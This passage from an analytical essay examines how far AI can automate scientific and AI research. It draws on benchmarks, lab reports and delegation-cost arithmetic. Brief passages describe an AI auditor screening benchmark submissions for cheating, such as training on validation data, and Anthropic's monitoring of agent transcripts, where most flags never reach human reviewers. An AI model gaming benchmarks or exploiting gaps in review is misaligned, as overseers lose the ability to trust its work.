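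The data are consistent with this. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's models with practitioners' descriptions of business processes and lists of occupational tasks ordered by a language model. In both sources of task order, steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were also more likely to be done by AI. However, these are ordinary business workflows, and the pattern could arise because consecutive AI steps need less checking, even if quality does not multiply across steps.

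Learning can also limit the gains from partial automation. *Workflows and Automation* models clusters of tasks in which doing one task makes a worker better at the others. When AI can do only the first few, it has little or no effect, because workers keep doing those tasks to stay good at the rest. A biologist who stops running assays may become worse at spotting readings from a contaminated plate. The gain comes when AI can do most of the cluster and practice matters less.

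### What happens to the value of human work

Gans and Goldfarb's third result is that workers can earn more under partial automation, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining tasks more valuable. According to Clark, they use bank tellers as an example. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' original work, but teller employment did not collapse, and the job shifted towards advising customers and building relationships with them.

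In the $1 million project, automating five steps makes the quality of the researcher's work more valuable and extra time less valuable. When the researcher does everything, raising the quality of one step by 0.01 is worth about $3,900. Once AI does five steps at a quality of 0.99, the same improvement in one of the researcher's steps is worth about $7,700. The value of an extra day of the researcher's time falls from about $3,900 to $1,900, because the researcher already spends plenty of time on the remaining steps. A laboratory in this position would gain more from a researcher with better judgement than from longer hours.

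Gans and Goldfarb assume that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. Under that assumption, good automation can also make an extra day spent on the remaining work more valuable. Whether research wages rise therefore depends partly on how quickly extra effort stops improving that work. It also depends on how much more funders want to buy when research gets cheaper.

### Research that needs only one success

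In much of research, failed attempts do not reduce the value of a successful one. A chemist can test a thousand compounds and keep only the best. Kremer acknowledges that his model does not cover every kind of teamwork, and gives the example of a backup pilot. If two pilots each have a 0.9 chance of flying the aeroplane safely and either can take over from the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.99, whereas multiplying their qualities would give 0.81.

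If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1−p)^N. If we treat the unaided ten-step project's value of 0.35 as its probability of complete success, five attempts give a 0.88 chance that at least one works, nearly as good as a single attempt with nine steps perfected. Here quantity makes up for quality, which is impossible within one of Kremer's production chains. AI therefore suits research that needs only one success, even when most of its attempts are bad, as long as they are cheap to run.

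Clark reports an experiment by the Japanese AI company Sakana that shows how large the effect can be. A language model wrote programs for Core War, a 1980s programming game in which programs try to crash one another. A program from a single attempt beat 1.7 percent of the human-written programs it faced. Picking the best of many attempts produced a set that could beat 22.1 percent. When the researchers instead evolved a specialised program against each opponent, the resulting set beat 89.1 percent.

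Core War is an unusually favourable case, because playing the game shows immediately which program is better. A laboratory test can be wrong. Suppose one compound in a hundred works, and a screening test passes all of those but also 10 percent of the rest. Screening 1,000 compounds then gives 10 real hits and 99 false ones. The test now limits the value of the search, because generating more candidates still produces about ten false hits for every real one.

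Repeated attempts also do not help when they all share the same mistake. If every attempt in the ten-step project uses the same cell line, and there is a 0.9 chance that the line is correctly labeled, the project's chance of success cannot exceed 0.9. A badly chosen question, or an error that every copy of an AI model makes, limits the chance of success in the same way.

Kremer's model fits research best when a project is hard to repeat and errors are hard to detect. Examples include large clinical trials, space telescopes, and studies that follow children for decades, where researchers cannot go back to measure something they missed in the first year. Compound screening, the search for new materials and software tuning depend instead on the best result from many tries. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines both patterns in a model of whole economies. Problems at one point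 in a production chain can greatly reduce output, but where products substitute easily for one another, the most productive firms or sectors have a disproportionate effect.

Many projects begin with many attempts, only one of which has to work, and end with work in which every step has to be right. Drug development starts with thousands of candidates and ends with a trial of one. A mathematician can try many approaches to a proof, but every step of the finished proof must be correct. Kremer's model for work done in stages suggests putting the best people in the later stages, because a late mistake destroys more work than an early one. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. In the hundred-day project, an error that ruins the first step wastes ten days if someone notices it at once, while the same error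 in the last step wastes a hundred. AI of uncertain quality is therefore safer in the early stages, provided that people catch its mistakes there. A mislabelled cell line that nobody notices until the final stage wastes as much work as a late error.

### Measures that add up exposed tasks

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from an exposure index, which adds up the tasks in an occupation that AI could help with. The best-known study, as aleximas explains, counts a task as directly exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes. The study found that about 19 percent of US workers may have half or more of their tasks affected. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together to determine output, such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they leave out what people do with the time they save.

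An index can mislead about research output as well. The hundred-day project is 50 percent exposed whether AI does its five steps at a quality of 0.99 or 0.7, but its value is 0.74 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues found that among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI was used for fewer of those steps when they were more scattered. The problem may be worse once employers redesign jobs around AI. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a statistical comparison of wages and exposure can then get even the direction of the effect wrong.

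The automated share has a similar weakness, because it depends on what counts as being able to do a task. Suppose AI reaches a quality of 0.95 on all ten steps of the project, where the researcher originally managed 0.9. A survey that compared the two step by step would put the automated share at 100 percent. But the project is worth most, about 0.64, when AI does seven steps and the researcher spends the whole hundred days on the other three. Handing over those three as well would lower the project's value to 0.60, though it would free the researcher to work on something else.

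## Which stages of research AI can perform now

AI systems do well at some research tasks and badly at others that a person would find about equally hard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was only 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

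This uneven boundary of ability is called the jagged frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase in 2023. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, reported an experiment in which management consultants who used GPT-4 did better on most tasks but worse on one chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. OpenAI used the phrase in the title of its November 2026 report on its own research.

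Broad job descriptions hide how uneven AI's abilities are. O\*NET, the standard database of US occupations, lists "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as a single task for computer scientists. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, instead divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. It splits a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. The tasks fall into six phases, which also fit the drug project from the first section reasonably well.

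| Phase | In AI research | In a drug project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, continue or fund | which mutation to target |
| Design | research ideas, engineering specifications | hypothesis, doses and controls |
| Build | code and datasets | analysis software, compound library |
| Run | training runs, tests, hardware, serving | assays, animal studies, trials |
| Analyse | results of experiments, behaviour of models | measurements and side effects |
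| Communicate | findings, feedback, decisions | papers and reports |

Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result.

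### Choosing a question

People still make most decisions about what to study. OpenAI used Epoch's phases to classify the text its agents produced in 2026. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. Volume is a weak measure, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that its staff set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

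In interviews for the November report, some of OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), they attributed a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra to people. They said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

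*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this kind of judgement on a larger scale. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the choices of human researchers working in the same areas, and the agents fall well short. Even populations of agents 17 times as large level off well below the human level. This supports Tadepalli's objection that many weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one.

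Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did, even though the later ones may have seen the human research during training. This could mean that progress in other abilities has not improved how models choose questions, or that newer models propose different ideas, some of them good. A proposal that no human group pursued may be a bad idea or an overlooked one, and comparing it with human choices does not show which.

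### Reading the literature and forming a hypothesis

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) points out that as knowledge grows, each generation of researchers has to learn more before it can contribute, which lengthens training and narrows specialties. AI can do much of this reading. To assess the originality of 540 solutions to AI research problems in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had a model with web access search the literature for precedents, taking up to 100 steps per solution. If each search took a person four hours, all 540 would take more than a year of full-time work.

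Giving AI agents more to read about a field does not by itself lead them to choose better research ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, richer information mainly changed how widely the agents' proposals spread across the field, and had much less effect on how closely they followed human research.

The agents' main weakness was in turning the directions that a community works on into the concrete approaches it goes on to pursue. They were better at finding the directions. In the drug project, such an agent might correctly suggest targeting the mutated protein, but not the class of compounds that a good chemist would try against it. If this holds in other fields, researchers who ask AI for a topic may get a reasonable one and still have to work out the hypothesis themselves.

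### Designing experiments

AI does much better once someone has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. Their benchmark has eight new problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics chip and reports the outcome. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

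For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to review the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

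The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to reach a given score, compared with the best expert. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

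The quality of the final solutions relative to the experts' improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period without accelerating. Recent progress has therefore been mostly in how quickly models reach a good solution. Performance also varies widely around the benchmark average, and multipliers on individual problems often differ by orders of magnitude.

TasteVal counts against the broad version of the common prediction that judgement will be the last task left to human researchers, since choosing the next experiment and learning from the previous one are a large part of a researcher's judgement. It also suggests that AI does not take over research tasks in order from menial to intellectual. Agents from the same year usually failed when OpenAI's researchers asked them to write serving code.

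However, the test favours AI in one respect, because every problem came with a quick score that contained little noise, which most research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four problems by withholding the scoring method and all intermediate scores. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four problems, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its multiplier would be about 1.1, close to that of the best experts with full information.

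The benchmark leaves out the choice of problem, so it doesn't contradict *IdeaTaste*. The two results may differ because an agent in TasteVal finds out within hours whether its idea worked, whereas an agent that proposes a research project gets no answer until someone carries it out.

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the models' 540 solutions into those that followed an existing recipe, combined published components, changed the structure of a component, or contained a component that was new to the literature. No solution contained a new component, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. An incomplete literature search can't explain this result, because missing a precedent would have made a solution look more original than it was.

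The human experts produced no inventions either. Of their solutions, 20 percent followed existing recipes, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent changed a published component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or these problems may not need it. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks an ability that people have.

### Writing code and running experiments

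AI research companies have handed over more work in programming than in any other stage of research. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output at OpenAI. It kept growing, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal channel for technical support also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

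These changes in behaviour are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of whether an agent succeeded. OpenAI's success rates do. The company uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a task would have taken a person and whether the agent completed it. EconoTimes gives the November results for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
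|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents complete many other tasks with some help. OpenAI's September report found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, in which a person corrected or redirected the agent mid-task. The rate of unaided success therefore understates how much work agents take over. A researcher who spends 20 minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task has still handed over most of the six hours, before counting the time it takes to check the result. But someone who knows enough to notice when the agent is going wrong has to be available.

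The difference between 79 percent for monitoring runs and 25 percent for serving code probably has several causes, though OpenAI's figures don't show what they are. An agent that monitors a run looks for known problems in a stream of measurements. Serving code has to work within a large existing system, where a small mistake can slow or break a product for all its users. The tasks in the two categories may also differ in length.

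### Which tasks researchers delegate

Success rates on delegated tasks depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose that agents' success rates stay fixed at 60 percent on routine tasks and 10 percent on open-ended ones. If 26 percent of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23 percent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the routine share rises to 72 percent, the overall rate doubles to 46 percent. This would reproduce OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks without any improvement in the models.

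OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Such a change could make the models' progress look larger or smaller than it was. According to the September report, researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. The benchmark results strongly suggest that the models improved between March and October, but they can't be used to determine how much of the doubling came from better models.

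Selection matters even more for the automated share, because an agent's success rate covers only the tasks it receives. If researchers delegate 40 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46 percent of those, the agents finish about 18 percent of all tasks of that length. They might have completed some of the others, but probably at a lower rate, since researchers tend to keep the tasks they expect agents to fail.

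The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This probably underrepresents tasks that call for judgement, because it may take months to learn whether an agent's research plan was good, while it is usually clear from the record whether a program runs. The November comparison used an updated method.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* avoids some of these problems by sampling from all of the company's work, not only the delegated part. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into the 378 categories mentioned earlier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude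 rated the category on Epoch's scale.

By August, Claude led (level 4 on Epoch's scale) 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. AI therefore takes part in almost all of the work, but people still direct or supervise all of it.

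The index also has weaknesses. Claude rates itself, and the sample is unlikely to include work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation in which two people decide to drop a project. The 26 percent figure is not an automated share as the task model defines it, because a person may still spend considerable time on work that AI leads.

Benchmarks avoid the selection problem by giving every model the same tasks, but keeping them informative has become difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

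### Physical experiments

AI research is unusual because nearly all of its experiments run on computers, so an agent that can write code can also carry them out. In most of biology, chemistry and physics, a person or machine has to handle physical materials.

Design is advancing quickly there too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules, though specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

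An 11 percent success rate is useful in this research because one success is often enough. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding, 20 designs give a 90 percent chance that at least one binds. But a laboratory still has to make and test all 20 proteins, and binding is only an early step towards a drug.

AI can also give instructions to the person doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. One likely reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong, which written advice conveys poorly.

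The trial is limited as evidence about research today because it used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and a trial of this size could have missed a moderate benefit. Trained biologists may also gain more than novices, since they know what to ask and can carry out the answer. Still, the result shows that a model's score on written tests of laboratory methods is a poor guide to what its users can do in the laboratory.

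In self-driving laboratories, robots carry out the experiments and software chooses the next one from the results. An early and much-debated example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which Szymanski and colleagues described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). Its robots mixed and heated powders to make solid compounds, and its software interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and argued that the laboratory had not made any new materials. The robots had done the physical work, but one of the main complaints was that the automated analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable.

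Robots suit procedures that a laboratory repeats many times with small variations. They are much less useful for new techniques, animal care, or instruments that someone must adjust for hours before they work. Clinical trials require patients as well as physical work, and the law limits what AI may decide in them.

### Analysing results

Agents process data quickly, but they are less careful than good researchers about checking whether a result is real. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a training run.

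This habit matters more when experiments are plentiful. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect. The best of the 20 will appear almost two points better than average. An agent that builds on the best result will accumulate changes that do nothing, and the more experiments it runs, the more convincing the best one looks. Repeating the most promising experiments would expose the mistake with few extra runs, so developers may be able to train this weakness away.

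Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway unless the code was faulty. The human experts typically changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to see what caused a difference.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, models had to choose their own way to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. In ordinary research nobody supplies a score, so a poor choice of measure can make the whole analysis meaningless.

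AI may also reduce the number of experiments researchers need to run. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. A naive forecaster would guess that the next score will equal the last one, while a perfect forecaster would be wrong only because of random variation. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. Like predictions of protein structure, good forecasts would make experiments less of a bottleneck. The predictions so far cover small experiments run on computers, and the results of cell culture experiments are likely to be harder to forecast.

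### Writing and reviewing

Language models write fluent text, but this doesn't mean the writing stage is fully automated. In the November interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop", a common term for plentiful, low-quality AI output. If a draft takes a minute to generate but colleagues need an hour to decipher it, the work has moved from the writer to the readers.

Reports of routine results are easier for AI to write. In TasteVal, the coding agent wrote the report on every experiment, and both the human experts and the models planned their next steps from these reports. Some writing may also become unnecessary instead of being handed over to AI. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarises key findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share information in other ways. A survey that still listed the memo as a task would then include work that no longer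 needs to be done.

In review, AI mostly does the first screening and people make the final decision. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission for cheating, such as training on data reserved for validation, and then checked each flagged submission by hand. This saves most of the labour, but people never see the violations that the auditor misses.

Anthropic monitors its own agents in a similar way. According to IT之家, its software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. People alone could not screen this many transcripts. The company still relies on people to review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review is now the constraint there, which the company describes as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

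### Systems that run whole projects

Some AI systems now connect all these stages. *IdeaTaste* describes "AI scientists" that can generate ideas, relate them to earlier work, run experiments and write papers largely on their own. But the study's own results show that idea generation is weak, and a system that starts from a poor question will still carry it through to a finished paper.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested having Claude Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write and run the code, instead of passing descriptions to a separate agent. The combined agent's multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separate, a difference well within the margin of error. It cost about half as much and ran about three times as many training runs, but was slightly more likely to mistake noise for progress. For a fixed problem with a clear score, one agent can handle design, code and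 analysis at close to the level of the best expert.

Longer projects still need people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision.

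AI seems to be speeding up the research process as a whole, even with people in charge of every project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. According to The Rundown AI, they improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

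METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI is also strongest at clearly defined tasks, so progress on them may be weak evidence of how well it can do research whose goals are still unclear.

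## What it costs to hand over a task and check the result

A task that AI can do still takes some human time, because someone has to explain it, check the result, and redo the work if the result is bad. OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but the company's researchers probably save much less than 46 percent of the time those tasks used to take.

### The arithmetic of delegation

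Suppose a researcher gives an agent one attempt at a task and does it by hand if the attempt fails. The expected human time is:

human hours = briefing + checking + (1 − success rate) × doing it oneself

This example uses a task that a researcher could do in three hours. It assumes that briefing the agent takes 0.2 hours and checking its result takes 0.5, which are illustrative times, not measured ones. The first three success rates in the table are OpenAI's figures for writing serving code, for two-to-four-hour tasks in general, and for monitoring training runs.

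| Success rate | Hours if the researcher redoes failures | Time saved | Hours if the agent retries until it succeeds | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.95 | 2% | 2.80 | 7% |
| 46% | 2.32 | 23% | 1.52 | 49% |
| 79% | 1.33 | 56% | 0.89 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.70 | 77% | 0.70 | 77% |

If a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its result take 0.7 hours, delegation breaks even when the agent succeeds 23 percent of the time (0.7 divided by 3). If the task took half an hour by hand, the same overhead would make delegation slower even with a perfect agent.

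Retrying looks much better than redoing the work, but only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that failed because it misunderstood the serving system will probably fail again. A researcher can often repair a bad result or redirect the agent partway through, which takes less work than starting over.

The results are also sensitive to checking time. Some analyses are so hard to verify that the checker has to repeat half the work. If checking takes 1.5 hours, delegating the task at a 46 percent success rate takes 3.3 hours, longer than doing it by hand.

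*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the time spent on repairs. The experts needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and they preferred the drafts of GPT-5, a 2025 model, to human work 39 percent of the time. If an expert redoes all the other drafts from scratch, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If repairs take no time, it goes 3.56 times as fast. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise this only to 3.7, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing.

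Briefing and checking also lower the ceiling on effective researchers. With σ near zero and researchers free to change tasks, AI that does 90 percent of the work without taking any human time makes each researcher count as ten. If every three hours of that work still needs 0.7 hours of briefing and checking, people spend 31 hours on what used to take 100, so the ceiling is 3.2 even if the AI never fails. If the AI succeeds 79 percent of the time and people redo the failures, the ceiling drops to 2.

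### When errors go unnoticed

These calculations assume that the check catches every failure. If it catches only four out of five, at a success rate of 46 percent, the researcher's time falls from 2.3 hours to 2.0 because the researcher doesn't redo the failures that the check misses. But 11 percent of the results are now wrong. If each wrong result later wastes 30 hours, perhaps because a colleague builds an experiment on it, the average total time per task rises to 5.2 hours. That is longer than the three hours the task would take without AI, assuming that work done by hand is free of errors.

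Lijo therefore proposes reporting time saved together with the extra errors that get through. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives a break-even time, and using AI is worthwhile only if an unnoticed error takes less time than this to put right. In the 2023 jagged frontier experiment, consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished a task beyond its abilities in 26 minutes, compared with 38 for the control group. But only 60 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5 percent for the control group. The break-even time was 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. In a drug project, a wrong result that reaches animal studies could set the work back by months.

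How long someone should check a draft depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lijo models a person who needs five minutes on average to find an error, if there is one, and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking. Going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy therefore saves as much time as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, provided missed errors waste enough time that checking is still worthwhile at 99.9 percent.

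In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, because people check less as the AI improves. The rate of errors that get through stays at 0.85 percent until the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check. The exact numbers depend on how quickly people find errors, but regardless of that speed, people who trust the AI too much check less and let more errors through.

A laboratory would also need to check many drafts to establish that checking is unnecessary. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, it would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At 20 such analyses a year, this would take more than 17 years.

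### How much accuracy is worth buying

Organisations can often make an AI system more accurate by paying for more data, more training or a larger model. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat accuracy as a continuous choice. A firm can leave a task to people, buy enough accuracy for AI to do all of the automatable part, or stop at a lower accuracy and have people finish the rest. Its total cost is:

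cost = (1 − δr) × cost of doing everything by hand + cost of the AI system

Here δ is the share of the task that AI could in principle do, and r is the share of that labour the system actually saves. Li and colleagues derive r from how much uncertainty the AI removes, assuming that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, with no room for error. A system that reliably narrows the list to five saves 1 − ln 5/ln 500, or 74 percent, of the work.

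The cost of a system rises steeply with its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations and used the results to estimate what each improvement in accuracy requires. For a task with two possible answers, a small system saves 80 percent of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large saves 91 percent. With 500 possible answers, the same upgrade raises the saving from 35 to 75 percent, so it may be worth paying for in that task but not in the simpler one.

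Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. If each firm has to develop its own systems, the work worth automating accounts for only 10.8 percent of the pay for these tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one system for each task could serve the whole economy, the total would be 99.6 percent, including 95.8 points from full automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but their estimates support this mainly where few users share the development cost.

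Millions of people can share an AI system that writes code or searches the literature, but only one laboratory may need a system that reads the output of its custom-built microscope. Li and colleagues estimate that zoologists and wildlife biologists spend 13 percent of their time on two visual tasks. Even if similar organisations shared the systems, they estimate that AI would save only 7 percent of these workers' time, all through partial automation. The estimates cover only image recognition, and the cost formula has no separate term for briefing the AI or checking its work. Including those costs would make partial automation less attractive.

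### One check for several steps

One way to save checking time is to give AI several consecutive steps and check only the last result, as with the data scientist's report. Demirer and colleagues calculate the expected human time for such a chain as the time to brief the AI and check the last step, divided by the product of all the steps' success rates. They assume that the AI retries the whole chain until it succeeds. One of their examples has three steps, with times here in minutes:

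| Step | By hand | Briefing and checking one AI attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are faster to do by hand and only the third is worth handing over, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Handing over all three as a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI usually fails at the second step, but having a person do that step would break the chain and add back the 25 minutes of work on the first.

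Most of this gain comes from the retries, since the chain succeeds only 26 percent of the time. If the person redid everything by hand after one failure, the chain would take 33.0 minutes, compared with 35.8 for handing over the third step alone. The example also assumes that four minutes of checking the final output will reveal a mistake in any step, but a reader of a finished report may be unable to tell that the AI fetched the wrong data.

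If people redo failed work themselves, chaining tasks saves human time over delegating them separately only when the AI is reliable. With the briefing and checking times used earlier, three consecutive three-hour tasks take 2.6 hours of human time when delegated separately and 2.0 when chained, if the AI succeeds at each task 95 percent of the time. At 79 percent, separate delegation takes 4.0 hours and chaining takes 5.3, because about half of the chains fail and a person must then redo all nine hours of work. Chaining takes less human time once the success rate per task is above about 91 percent.

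Another example from Demirer and colleagues shows why the order of steps matters. Two of its steps suit AI and two do not. When the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile, and a person does everything in 28 minutes. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. In the drug project, a week of bench work separates the design of an assay from the analysis of its results, so someone has to check the design before the bench work and the analysis afterwards. In AI research, one agent can design, run and analyse an experiment before anyone looks at the result.

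Long unbroken chains of AI steps still seem rare. In the occupational data that Demirer and colleagues used, the average chain was 1.45 steps long. They also found that AI does less when the steps suited to it are scattered, but this effect is clear only in the practitioners' descriptions of business processes. In the occupational data, they could not distinguish it from zero.

### When output grows faster than review

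Software companies already produce more AI-written work than their staff can easily check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same months.

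The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the company handled most of the additional code through AI review and approvals without comment.

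The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain, and defects that nobody has traced to a change. The measures would be even less informative in science, because a faulty change to a product often causes a visible failure, while a faulty analysis may produce a plausible number that nobody questions.

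Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to adoption than others of similar size by the same author.

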